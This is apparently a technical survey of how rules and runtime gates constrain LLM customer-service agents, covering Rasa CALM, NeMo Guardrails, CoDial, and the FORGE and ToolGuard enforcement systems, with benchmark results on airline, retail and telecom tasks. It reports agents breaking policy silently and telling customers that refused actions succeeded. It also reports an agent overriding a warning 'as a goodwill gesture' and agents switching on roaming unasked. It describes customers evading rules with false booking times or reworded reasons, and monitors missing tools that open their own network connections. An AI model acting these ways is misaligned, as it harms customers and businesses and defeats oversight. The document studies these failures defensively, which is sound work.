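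A dialogue manager, which is ordinary code, validates the commands and applies them to a stack of unfinished flows. It always runs the flow on top. If a customer interrupts one task with another, the new flow goes on top, and the old one resumes when the new one finishes. CALM comes with ready-made flows, called repair patterns, for handling corrections, interruptions and cancellations, and the developer can replace them.

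The model can fill slots and add flows to the stack, but it cannot directly remove or edit a flow already there. Bocklisch and colleagues conclude that a malicious user cannot override the business logic through prompt injection, which is text written to make a model ignore its instructions. They are right that the user cannot override the flow's steps, but a wrong command can still give the flow bad input.

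Agents with too many flows to fit in the prompt have another weak point. CALM includes only the flows whose descriptions most resemble the customer's message, and the model is unlikely to start a flow it hasn't been shown. Bocklisch and colleagues report that the right flow was always among the top 20 in their experiments. But their test assistant had only 14 flows, so if they measured this with it, the result was guaranteed.

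### A correction and a question in one message

Suppose a customer has asked to send $55 to John, and the transfer flow has reached its confirmation question. Instead of answering it, the customer writes, "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?" Bocklisch and colleagues translate this message into two commands:

```
SetSlot(amount, 45)
StartFlow(check_balance)
```

They don't print the stack for this example, but their rules imply the following sequence.

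| Step | What happens | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | The flow is waiting for the customer to confirm $55 to John | `transfer_money` |
| Interpretation | The model emits the two commands | `transfer_money` |
| Commands | The dialogue manager changes the amount to 45 and adds the balance flow | `check_balance`, `transfer_money` |
| Repair | The amount already had a value, so the manager adds the correction pattern | correction, `check_balance`, `transfer_money` |
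| Correction runs | The agent tells the customer that it has updated the amount | `check_balance`, `transfer_money` |
| Balance flow runs | The agent looks up the balance and reports it | `transfer_money` |
| Return to the transfer | The manager adds a pattern for resuming an interrupted flow, which runs and ends | `transfer_money` |
| Confirmation | The flow asks the customer to confirm $45 to John | `transfer_money` |

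The flow itself asks for confirmation again, so a "yes" at the end refers to the corrected amount. A developer should also test that the corrected amount goes through every check the old amount passed, because a customer might correct $55 to $5,500.

Some teams won't want customers to change the subject halfway through a payment. According to Rasa's *3.12 Launched*, flows have been able to block such digressions since that version, and slots can reject an invalid value as soon as the customer gives it.

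NeMo Guardrails has more trouble with this message because it keeps only the first line of the model's answer as the canonical form. If that line is `correct amount`, no flow for balance questions starts. If the model writes a phrase that covers both requests, probably no flow matches, and the model chooses the next step. It may well respond sensibly, since it has the whole conversation as context, but no rule ensures that it does.

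A default setting can reintroduce the same problem in CALM. Developers may keep an older intent classifier alongside the language model. According to Rasa's documentation, once the classifier has started a flow, CALM skips the model to save a call. If the classifier detected only the balance question in the example, the correction would be lost, and the flow would later ask the customer to confirm $55. Setting `minimize_num_calls` to false prevents this.

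### What the code decides in each design

| | NeMo Guardrails | Rasa CALM |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | One short phrase, guided by examples | One or more commands from a closed list |
| What picks the next step | A matching flow, or the model if there is none | The flow on top of the stack |
| Request that nobody foresaw | The model proposes a step | A refusal, a knowledge-base search or a human |
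| Reply | Prewritten where a text exists, otherwise generated | Prewritten and optionally rephrased; answers from a knowledge base may be generated |

How an agent handles unforeseen requests matters most for safety. Suppose a customer asks a bank's agent to add a partner to a credit card, but the bank has no flow for this. In NeMo Guardrails, the model might propose an apology, or it might propose asking for the partner's date of birth, which would begin a procedure that doesn't exist. CALM's model has no command for inventing a procedure; according to Rasa's *Dialogue Understanding*, commands can draw only on existing flows and knowledge bases.

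The drawback of fixed flows is that a CALM agent can't carry out a task nobody has written down. *ADL* (Zeng and Yan, 2025) argues that service bots with rigid flows "fall apart" once users have more freedom. The chatbot-building language it presents puts most of the business logic into plain English for a model to follow. Developers can also code flows, but even in those they can write a condition as an English sentence and let the model judge whether it holds.

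Their objection applies best to flows that script both sides of a conversation, which CALM's flows do not. The part that still applies to CALM is that a user may ask for a task that no flow covers. Whether the agent should then improvise depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A bookshop's agent, one of Zeng and Yan's examples, can improvise a recommendation without much harm. A bank is unlikely to want its agent to improvise a transfer, because an invented procedure may lose money, while a refusal only means the customer has to phone.

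### When a model rewrites an approved reply

Prewritten replies are safe but often clumsy, so CALM has an optional component that uses a language model to rephrase them to suit the conversation. In an example from Bocklisch and colleagues, a customer wants to add a partner to a credit card, and the model changes the prewritten reply "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" to "Unfortunately, I cannot help you add users to your card." Colang 2.0 has a similar feature. In an example from NVIDIA's *LLM Flows*, the instruction `bot say something like "How are you"` produces "Hi there, how are you today?"

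The rewritten refusal is more helpful and more specific, but it makes a claim about adding users to cards that nobody at the bank approved. Other rewrites could do more damage. The model might change the approved text "Your refund may take up to ten days" to "You'll have your refund within ten days", which turns a possibility into a promise. Or it might shorten "Please confirm: you want to transfer $45 to John?" to "Shall I go ahead with the transfer to John?" The customer's "yes" would then no longer confirm an amount, although the flow would treat it as if it did.

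Such errors are hard to detect by checking the flow, because the rewrite happens after the flow has selected the right reply. Bocklisch and colleagues acknowledge that a rewrite may not keep the exact meaning, and leave developers to decide whether that is acceptable. A reasonable policy is to rephrase greetings and small talk, but send the approved wording whenever a reply contains an amount, a deadline or a decision, or asks for consent.

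According to Rasa's change log, a bug fix from late October 2026 makes the agent send the original reply if the model provider returns an error during rephrasing, instead of getting stuck in repeated calls. The fix does not address rephrased replies that change the original meaning.

### The same names in late 2026

Both products now cover more than the designs described so far, so the name alone no longer indicates whether flows control a conversation.

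NVIDIA still documents canonical forms and flows, but companies also use NeMo Guardrails just as a filter. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes one service that checks the user's message, has a model generate a reply, and checks the reply before returning it. Another service only checks text. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) puts the toolkit in front of an existing banking agent without changing the agent's code. Such a filter can stop the agent from explaining cheque fraud, but the agent still decides the order of its own steps.

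CALM has replaced Rasa's older intent-based software, which is now in maintenance mode. Rasa tunes CALM's prompts for newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rasa has also added components that leave more to the model. For example, a beta feature available since version 3.14 lets developers include ReAct sub-agents, in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

On October 20, 2026, Rasa released a beta of Mantle, a separate way of building agents from skills, memory, responses and Python tools. The assistant in Rasa's visual editor now builds Mantle agents and doesn't offer CALM's flow tools while doing so. Anyone assessing a "Rasa agent" should therefore check whether a CALM flow, a sub-agent or a Mantle skill controls each action that matters.

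### The first evaluations

The first tests of both systems used models that are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest, though some patterns in them still help explain the designs.

Rebedea and colleagues tested NeMo Guardrails on 231 messages to a bank, with at most three for each of 77 intents. They turned the intents into canonical forms with simple flows and counted how often the system reached the right form and the right next step. The best model, text-davinci-003, produced the right form for 77% of the messages when it could draw on all the example messages. The share fell to 65% with three examples per form and 50% with one.

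When gpt-3.5-turbo chose its own words, it scored 38% if its phrase had to match the expected one exactly. The score rose to 73% when the researchers also accepted phrases with a similar meaning. The model had understood many of the messages but given them names that no flow recognised.

At the time, the three steps together cost about three times as much as a plain model call and took about three times as long, because they ran one after another. The test also covered only single messages, so it didn't measure how the system handles a correction halfway through a task.

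Bocklisch and colleagues compared CALM, using GPT-4, with Rasa's intent-based software on whole conversations. They used each to build the same assistant for a bank account with travel rewards, which handled tasks such as transferring money, replacing a card and searching for hotels. Of 71 test conversations, averaging 7.8 turns, the CALM version passed 95.8% and the intent-based version 47.9%. The CALM version was also shorter, with 1,169 lines of code and data against 1,713.

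The older, intent-based design did nearly as well as CALM on the largest group of tests, passing 22 of 24. Across the other 47 tests, it passed 12 and CALM passed 44. Much of that difference comes from CALM's repair patterns, which handle corrections and changes of subject that a developer would have to program one by one in the intent-based design.

Two features of the test make 95.8% a poor estimate of how well CALM would do with real customers. The researchers used the 71 conversations to guide their work on both versions, so neither was tested on anything new. The conversations also take different paths but don't vary how people phrase the same request. The test is convincing evidence that flows with repair patterns can represent complicated conversations, but, as Bocklisch and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure how often the model misreads an unusual sentence.

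### CoDial: compiling a flow diagram into Colang

Writing flows still requires someone comfortable with YAML or Colang. *CoDial* (Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lets a domain expert draw the task as a diagram, from which a language model writes the Colang code.

Each box in the diagram requests information, calls an outside program, or informs the user and perhaps asks for confirmation. The arrows between boxes can have conditions. The designer can add responses that apply at any point, such as a reply to a greeting, and fallback replies for when nothing else fits. The system stores the diagram as JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and a model translates the JSON into a program.

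The researchers tried two versions. In the free version, the model gets an extract from the Colang manual and decides how to structure the code. In the structured version, the researchers prescribe a loop that runs on every turn. The program first checks for general requests such as greetings, then has a model extract each slot again from the whole conversation. If a value has changed, the program resets whatever depended on it, much as a correction in CALM leads to a new request for confirmation. Ordinary if-else statements then select the next action, and a model chooses only if they select nothing.

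They tested both versions on STAR, a collection of recorded conversations across 24 tasks in which a person played the agent and followed a given flow. The score is the share of turns on which the system picks the same action as that person.

| Version | Accuracy on STAR |
|---|---|
| Free code generation | 36.1% |
| Structured code generation | 60.1% |
| Structured, but a model picks the next action from the flow as text | 47.0% |
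| Structured, with the dataset's original flow diagrams | 51.1% |

The drop from 60.1% to 47.0% is the most useful result because it is close to a direct test of the idea behind fixed flows. The slot values were still available, but a model that read a simplified flow chose the recorded action less often than code that executed the flow. The model was the small GPT-4o mini, and a current model's score would probably drop less. Editing the diagrams by hand added nine points, so a badly drawn flow can lower the score nearly as much as letting the model choose the action.

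The scores are low partly because the people who played the agent didn't follow the flows consistently. An earlier system, AnyTOD, reached 68%, but its developers had to write the program for each task by hand and train the model on similar tasks.

On a second dataset, MultiWOZ, CoDial fulfilled the user's requests in 54.6% of conversations when the model extracted the slot values and in 75.3% when the correct values were supplied, so misread slots accounted for nearly half of the failures. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a small version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering raised the success rate with extracted values to 70.8%.

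Shayanfar and colleagues designed CoDial to handle one kind of task at a time. It lacks an equivalent of CALM's stack, so it handles switches between tasks poorly, such as when a customer goes from a hotel request to a taxi request. It also extracts every slot again on each turn, which makes long flows slower and more expensive.

### How strongly recorded state should bind the model

CALM's dialogue manager keeps a record of where each task stands and acts on it. A designer could instead show that record to the model and rely on the model to follow it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured the difference between these two approaches in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*

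Each agent received a project plan, such as buying equipment, in which some steps depended on others. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order and changed the plan midway. To trap the agent, the user might ask for a step before its prerequisites were complete, or mention a finished step in a way that sounded like a new order. The agent passed only if it carried out every step exactly when it should, with no mistakes in the whole conversation.

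The researchers kept the task and the model the same and varied how the agent received the state of the project. At the first and weakest level, the agent had only the conversation so far. At the second, it had a checklist with the exact status of every step. At the third, directives on each turn stated what the status implied, for example that a step was already done. At the fourth and strongest, a gate also blocked any action that contradicted the status. Each figure below comes from 128 conversations about ten-step projects.

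| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Directives and gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Without reasoning, the agent benefited surprisingly little from an accurate checklist. In one conversation, it said the checklist already marked the step as done, then repeated the step. Directives worked to the extent that the model obeyed them. With the gate, it almost didn't matter whether the model obeyed, so the small model did as well as the large one.

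Stronger models need less of this help. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning passed all 32 of its conversations without a checklist or gate when the instructions stated that each step should happen only once. Without that sentence, it passed 16. Clear instructions can therefore help a capable model a good deal on simple tasks, but 32 scripted conversations with a cooperative user are weak evidence for relying on instructions alone with payments.

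Neither the directives nor the gate can act until a model works out which step the user means, so both are vulnerable to misreadings, as any interpretation layer is. The model was right practically every time with the original wordings. When another model had reworded the requests, interpretation accuracy was still nearly 98% per turn, but that amounts to about one misreading per 44-turn conversation. Success fell from 92% to 58% with directives and from 100% to 78% with the gate. Agents that had only the conversation or the checklist did no worse than before, since they didn't depend on this step.

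The gate could also mislead the user. In 70 of the 86 cases where it refused an action by the smaller model, the agent's reply read as if the action had succeeded, because the agent learned of the refusal only on the next turn. When the researchers notified it within the same turn, none of its replies to 89 refusals did this. Any agent that writes its reply before the code has accepted the action can make the same mistake, so this order is worth testing separately.

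Zhang and colleagues then built a gate from the airline policy in τ²-bench. The gate raised pass^1 for the larger Qwen model from 39% to 54%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 4 to 26 percentage points. It changed nothing for the smaller model, because that model rarely attempted an action the gate could catch.

The gate worsened performance on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent can recognise from ordinary text when a planned action is due. The smaller model scored 63% with the conversation alone and 72% with a record of its plans. A gate that enforced another model's judgement of whether an action was due lowered its score to 55%. In a typical run, the gate refused about 22 actions, 17 of which were correct. For cases like these, Zhang and colleagues recommend that a gate display its interpretation of which step the user means, and prompt the user to clarify when the step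 is unclear.

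## Checking each action before it runs

In an agent without flows, the model leads the conversation, but it can still change a booking only through a tool call. A gate checks that call first:

gate(tool name, arguments, stored state) → allow or reject

Reddy and colleagues also require that a gate write nothing and use no model, so the same call on the same data always gets the same verdict.

### From tool call to refusal

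Suppose a customer with an uninsured economy ticket, three days old, writes, "My plans have changed, please cancel." The policy forbids this, but the model overlooks the rule, obtains a "yes" and calls the cancellation tool. Four things then happen:

1. The program that normally passes tool calls on to the airline's system sends this one to the gates first.
2. The gates read the reservation and check their rules one after another. In the system that Reddy and colleagues built, the first rejection settles the matter.
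3. The cancellation tool never runs. In place of its result, the model receives a message that names the rule and the reason for the refusal.
4. The model decides what to do next. It can explain the refusal, look something up, hand over to a human or try a different call, which goes through the same gates.

In one test conversation described by Zhang and colleagues, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that met none of the four grounds for cancellation, and the agent tried to cancel it. After the attempt was refused, the agent went through the four grounds with the customer and explained why none applied. But agents don't always recover. In one task run by Reddy and colleagues, the gate prevented the forbidden change, but the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts.

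The refusal also tells the model what it got wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this information alone would be enough, using the airline tasks and the larger Qwen model, with 100 conversations per design. In one design, the agent saw the policy status of each record it looked up, such as whether the booking qualified for cancellation. In another, the agent received a warning when it attempted a forbidden change, but the change went through if it repeated the call.

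| Design | Success (pass^1) | Forbidden changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | 26 |
| Policy status shown with each record | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

The success rates of the last three designs are too close to rank. Only the gate stopped every forbidden change its rules covered. In one conversation that used the warning, the customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation, and the agent overrode the rule "as a goodwill gesture".

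### When the gate itself fails

A gate is a program, so it can crash or lose its connection to the database. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open so that bugs in the gates would not block permitted actions. When a gate fails, the call goes ahead and the system records the error. That is reasonable in an experiment, but at a real airline, a lost database connection could switch off the cancellation rules without any customer noticing. A gate that fails closed blocks the call instead, so the same fault would stop every cancellation, including those that the policy permits.

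As with a rule set's default, "allow" is usually a safe response to a failed gate if the tool only reads data. If a gate on a refund fails, however, blocking the refund and handing over to a human takes some staff time, while letting it through may lose the company money it never gets back. Someone should get an alert in either case, because a gate that has failed open looks the same as one that has nothing to block.

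The wording of a rule can also implicitly determine whether a call runs when a fact is missing. A ban may not apply in that case, as the Datalog version of the cancellation rule showed. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a system that turns written policies into gates. For confirmation and authorization, the system favors preconditions, which block a call until some condition holds, so a missing fact stops the call.

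A gate can also run without error and still make the agent useless. A language model turned the retail policy's instruction to authenticate the customer at the start into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. These included the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Yu and colleagues' software caught this by comparing the rule with the list of tools. When the researchers switched off all such checks in a separate test, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. Because the checks examine one rule at a time, they can miss two rules that block each other.

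### Silent violations on the airline tasks

Since the airline's tools don't check the policy, they process a forbidden cancellation like any other, and the agent tells the customer that it succeeded. Reddy and colleagues call this a silent policy violation. In their tests with gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. Silent policy violations make up at most that share, because it also includes other mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight or skipping a step.

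A second attempt may well succeed, but running the agent again doesn't solve the problem because the operator can't tell from the first attempt that it failed.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates by hand. One blocks cancellations that meet none of the policy's conditions, one checks the number and price of bags, and one stops the agent from changing the number of passengers. The fourth blocks changes to any record the agent hasn't read during the conversation. With these gates, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). Fifteen further runs of each task gave almost the same result, 30.8% without gates and 43.1% with them. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

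If the gates caused the gain, it should appear mainly on the tasks where a gate blocked something. A gate fired at least once on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those rose by 19.2 points. On the other 24, it rose by 5.0 points. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the total:

26/50 × 19.2 + 24/50 × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

About four-fifths of the gain therefore came from tasks where a gate fired. The remaining 2.4 points came from tasks where no gate fired and are probably due to chance, since the confidence interval for those tasks runs from −5.0 to 14.2.

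With gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, the same gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues ran this test only once, with five attempts per task, and the confidence interval for the gain, 0.4 to 20.8 points, nearly includes zero. The more solid finding is that gpt-5.2 still triggered a gate in 43 of 250 conversations. On the 18 tasks where this happened, its success rose from 33.3% to 66.7%, while on the other 32 it fell from 76.9% to 74.4%.

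The benefit of adding a gate to a model's judgement is especially clear in one task, where a customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several settings with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without it did so in at most one of 16. The gate reads the booking time from the airline's records, so the customer's claim doesn't affect its decision.

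In the version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, 24 of the 50 airline tasks require no change to the database. An agent that never changed anything would therefore end with the right database on 48% of the tasks, which is more than gpt-4o-mini managed even with gates. A gate can raise a weak agent's score just by making it do less, so a company whose agent needs to change bookings should look separately at the tasks that require a change.

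### One reliable gate and one bad one

Reddy and colleagues checked the gates' refusals against the benchmark's reference solutions, counting a refusal as right if the reference solution also avoids the call. They included a fifth gate, for basic-economy bookings, which was not in the main test. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed one of the five gates.

| Gate | Times fired | Right | Precision | Change when removed |
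|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation conditions | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Because it is deterministic, it repeated the same error every time, and in a live service it would have denied customers what they were entitled to.

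Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain. It fired most often and never wrongly, but removing it lowered the score by only two points, which is hard to reconcile with a total gain of 12. Removing any other gate raised the score, even the passenger gate, which had made no mistakes. Differences of this size may be mostly noise, but they don't support the idea that more gates are better. The researchers also wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so the precision figures may be somewhat inflated.

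Testing gates on recorded conversations is an easy way to find bad ones before they affect customers. Yu and colleagues run new rules over old conversations in which the agent had no gates, and count how often each rule would have blocked a call in a conversation that ended well. This test exposed a rule for a telecom company that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

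### Where the tools enforce their own conditions

In the retail part of the benchmark, the cancellation tool already checks that the order is pending and that the reason is valid. A forbidden call returns an error and changes nothing, so a gate with the same conditions adds no protection, but it can still do harm. When Reddy and colleagues tried retail gates on eight tasks, successful attempts fell from 40 of 64 to 37. The drop could be due to chance, but most of it came from a bug in a gate that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

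A company that controls its tools should usually put such conditions in the tools, so that they also apply to staff and other software using those tools. A gate makes sense when the company can't change the tool, or when a rule applies only to the agent.

In telecom, gates stay idle for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues found that in 54% of 114 telecom conversations, the larger Qwen model made changes that weren't in the reference solution, all of them permitted. In most cases, the agent had switched on roaming without being asked, and a gate that checks only stored state has no basis for blocking that.

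"Adds little" also refers to the benchmark's score, which doesn't cover the whole policy. Yu and colleagues tested gates on the full retail part with gemma-4-26B, a small open-weight model, and measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. The share of changes that broke a rule fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, while the success rate changed little, from 52.4% to 50.2%. Most of the blocked calls lacked the customer's confirmation, which the gate has to read from the conversation. The retail tools don't check for confirmation, so an agent can change an order without it and still match the expected database.

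### FORGE: checking an action against its history

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. The airline lets customers who held a business-class ticket claim compensation for a delay, but only after they have changed or cancelled the booking. If the change moved the customer to economy, the database may show only the new cabin. FORGE, the Datalog system from Palumbo and colleagues, keeps its own record of events, so its rules can still refer to the original cabin.

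The record contains every message, tool call and tool result, and links each event to the later events it may have influenced. For example, a model's reply depends on all the messages the model received, and a tool's result depends on the call that requested it. In a chat between one customer and one agent, the record is little more than a chronological log. The links matter more when several agents work at once and a rule depends on which approval led to which action.

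When the agent attempts an action, FORGE's monitor holds it back and finds the message that led to it. The monitor waits until the record includes everything that message depends on, because a verdict based on incomplete history could be wrong. It then gathers facts about the action, the requester's identity and earlier events, and runs the Datalog rules on them. If a rule denies the action, the agent receives an explanation instead of a result.

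Companies use policy engines such as Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar to control access to their systems. According to Palumbo and colleagues, these engines decide mainly based on who is asking and which resource they want to access. FORGE also considers the history of the agent's conversation.

FORGE's guarantee that a denied action never runs rests on two assumptions. The first is that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect. FORGE hooks into the functions that common agent frameworks use to call tools, and into the usual Python libraries for web requests. If a developer writes a tool that opens its own network connection, the monitor doesn't intercept that connection's traffic. Someone has to list all the ways the agent can affect the outside world and check that FORGE covers each one.

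The second assumption is that the facts supplied to the rules are true. This is fairly safe for a booking time that comes straight from the airline's database, but much less safe for a fact that FORGE's airline rules take from the conversation, such as "the customer asked for a checked bag". Kang and colleagues point out that the published rules detect such facts by searching for words from a handwritten list, and a customer can easily use words that aren't on it. The Datalog engine will then apply the rules correctly, but to a false statement.

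### FORGE's results in customer service

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on all 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, with three models and four attempts per task. The agents had the full policy in their prompt whether or not FORGE was active.

| Tasks | Agent | pass^1 without FORGE | pass^1 with FORGE | pass^4 without FORGE | pass^4 with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
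| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| Airline | Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail | Average | 86.3% | 87.4% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

GPT-5.2 accounts for most of the airline gain. Gemini did slightly worse with FORGE, but probably by chance. FORGE blocked Gemini on only two of the 50 tasks, and success on those two went up. The drop came from the other 48, where FORGE never intervened.

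To isolate the effect of enforcement, Palumbo and colleagues grouped each pairing of task and model by whether FORGE blocked any action during four attempts. In the 33 airline pairings where it did, the success rate was 38.6% without FORGE and 69.7% with it. In the other 117, the success rate was 84.8% in both conditions. They argue that where FORGE blocked nothing, conversations with and without it differ only by chance, so they attribute the 31-point gain in the first group to enforcement.

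This comparison is biased because the groups depend on what the agent happened to do while FORGE was active. If an agent attempts a forbidden action in one of five conversations on a task, the chance that it makes no attempt in four conversations is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the task then falls in the group without a block. All four conversations with FORGE are clean because the task would otherwise not be in that group. The four without FORGE were not selected this way, so a forbidden action still goes through in one of five on average. The two sets of conversations therefore differ even though FORGE never intervened.

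In the group with a block, this selection should work against FORGE, because the FORGE conversations contain more forbidden attempts than usual. Another effect may favour FORGE, because an agent has to get fairly far with a task before it attempts any change. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the 31 points are a poor estimate of what a block achieves. Reddy and colleagues' split by firing has the same weakness.

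The averages over all tasks don't have this problem because they don't depend on what FORGE blocked. If all the conversations are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points for the airline and 1.3 for retail. So the airline gain of 6.8 points is probably real, but the retail gain of 1.1 could easily be chance.

The retail success score also misses violations of some rules that FORGE enforces. Palumbo and colleagues searched for such violations in the retail conversations run without FORGE. In 17 conversations, the agent looked up product information before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those conversations still received full marks.

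### Gates that block too much

When FORGE denied an action, 76% of airline conversations and 82% of retail conversations still succeeded. Kang and colleagues got much worse results with ToolGuard, in which a language model writes the checks as Python code. They gave it a hand-corrected mapping from the policy to the tools, had GPT-5.4 write the code, and ran each airline task four times. Of the 50 tasks, 24 require the agent to refuse and 26 require it to change something. The table gives pass^4, first without ToolGuard and then with it.

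| Agent | All tasks | Tasks that require a refusal | Tasks that require a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% → 52% | 75% → 88% | 19% → 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 58% | 96% → 100% | 50% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 44% | 75% → 79% | 23% → 12% |

ToolGuard improved refusals for all three agents, but it blocked 71% to 79% of the calls that would have changed data. Average success per attempt fell for all three. Sonnet, the best agent without ToolGuard, lost the most because it had been completing many changes that ToolGuard prevented. Kang and colleagues were comparing ToolGuard with their own method, but the pattern is plausible because a careful model leaves few violations for a gate to catch, so the gate's mistakes matter more.

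Zhang and colleagues' rules would have blocked none of the 49 changes in the reference solutions, but they had corrected two of the rules using such solutions. When a model compiled the same policy again without those corrections, the new rules would have blocked ten of the 49, mostly because they were stricter about basic-economy bookings.

Yu and colleagues' gate also mishandled basic economy bookings. It blocked the whole flight-update tool for them, including the cabin changes that the policy permits. The researchers had checked the gate's refusals against their handwritten rules, but all 228 matched because the rules contained the same mistake. They found the error only after a language model reviewed refusals against the full policy and they compared the ones it flagged with the booking records.

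On the airline tasks with gemma-4-26B, the gates reduced the share of changes that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6%, and success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. The agent also made 116 changes instead of 353. With Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations. Both success rates are close to the 48% an agent could get without changing the database at all. The gates stopped many violations, but these results don't show that the agents became much more useful to customers.

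A gate helps more when the agent often attempts forbidden actions that the gate can detect. Zhang and colleagues found such attempts in 24% of conversations with the larger Qwen model, but in only 3.5% with the smaller one, which had gained nothing from the gate. The smaller model's mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payment methods or passenger details in calls that the policy permits. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these tests and probably attempt fewer forbidden changes. If so, a gate mainly protects them against rare violations, and its false refusals deserve at least as much attention as the violations it stops.

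### Delay and cost

The check itself takes almost no time. Palumbo and colleagues measured a median delay of 0.72 milliseconds per decision with 32 agents running at once, and Yu and colleagues measured 0.003 milliseconds for their simpler gates. When Yu and colleagues replaced the gates with a verifier, the average conversation went from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds, with no significant difference in success rate.

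Refusing an action adds more time and expense than checking it, because the model has to read each refusal and try something else. With FORGE, the average airline conversation took 70.7 seconds instead of 67.1 and cost 26.6 cents instead of 25.7. Palumbo and colleagues report increases of less than 7% in time and 4% in cost. Those limits hold for the averages over the three models, but Gemini's airline conversations took 8% longer and GPT-5.2's retail conversations cost 6% more.

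Frequent refusals make conversations longer for customers. Kang and colleagues found that, on tasks that required a change, ToolGuard added four to six turns to conversations that had averaged 18 to 23 turns. They attribute the extra turns to ToolGuard's fixed error messages, which led agents to retry blindly.

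## Applying rules that depend on what the user said

Two requirements in the airline policy look as exact as the 24-hour rule. The agent may book a flight only if the customer has confirmed the details, and insurance justifies a cancellation only if the customer's reason is health or weather. Code can apply both without error if its inputs include whether the customer confirmed and the reason for cancelling, but the airline's database contains neither fact.

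Suppose the agent lists the flights and the price, and the customer writes, "Sounds good, is there anything earlier?" Most people would take this as a question about other flights, not as consent. "Go on then" is consent, although it doesn't contain the word "yes". A bare "yes" may answer a question about insurance instead of the booking. Reasons for cancelling are just as hard to interpret. "My daughter has a fever" is about health, but the policy doesn't specify whose health counts, and only the airline can decide that.

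A developer can supply the missing fact with a keyword search, a small classifier, a model that fills in a field for code to test, or a second model that reads the whole conversation.

### Keyword matching

FORGE, the Datalog system from the previous sections, uses keywords for its airline rules. Kang and colleagues call it PCAS, which is the name that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, gave it in an earlier version of the same paper. One of the published rules, simplified, reads:

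```
Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, b), Retrieved(b),
           UserErrorReason(), not Eligible(b).
```

The rule denies a cancellation if the agent has looked up the booking, the customer's reason is a mistake such as an accidental booking, and the booking doesn't qualify on any other ground. Datalog evaluates this logic exactly, but `UserErrorReason()` depends on whether the customer's words appear on a handwritten list.

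If the list contains "accident" and "by mistake", the rule matches "I booked this by accident" but not "I must have clicked the wrong date". Palumbo and colleagues describe a test customer who tries to get around the restriction by calling an accidental booking a "change of plans". The policy covers neither reason, but this rule no longer applies once the customer gives the second one.

That customer still wouldn't get the cancellation, because the appendix contains a broader rule that denies every ineligible cancellation. The weak point is then the definition of eligibility, which for insured customers depends on whether their reason is covered. Suppose a developer detects covered reasons by searching for "sick", "ill", "medical" and "storm". The message "I've come down with flu" contains none of these, so the rule refuses a customer whom the policy covers. "I'm sick of waiting, just cancel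 it" passes because it contains "sick". A simple text search would also find "ill" inside "I will stay at home". The developer can fix each of these cases, but the search would still miss customers who write that their knee gave out or that the doctor won't let them fly.

Keyword matching is fast, always gives the same answer for the same text, and relies on a list of keywords that anyone can read. It works well when the developer controls the words, for instance when the customer has to press a button labelled "Confirm".

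Good record-keeping can also reduce the need for interpretation. In FORGE's retail rules, an earlier confirmation can carry over to an action if the confirmation concerns the same order and the agent's proposal matches the arguments of the call. Code can make that comparison exactly, so the language model only has to interpret whether the customer's reply meant yes. The airline rules don't link confirmations to actions in this way.

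### A small classifier

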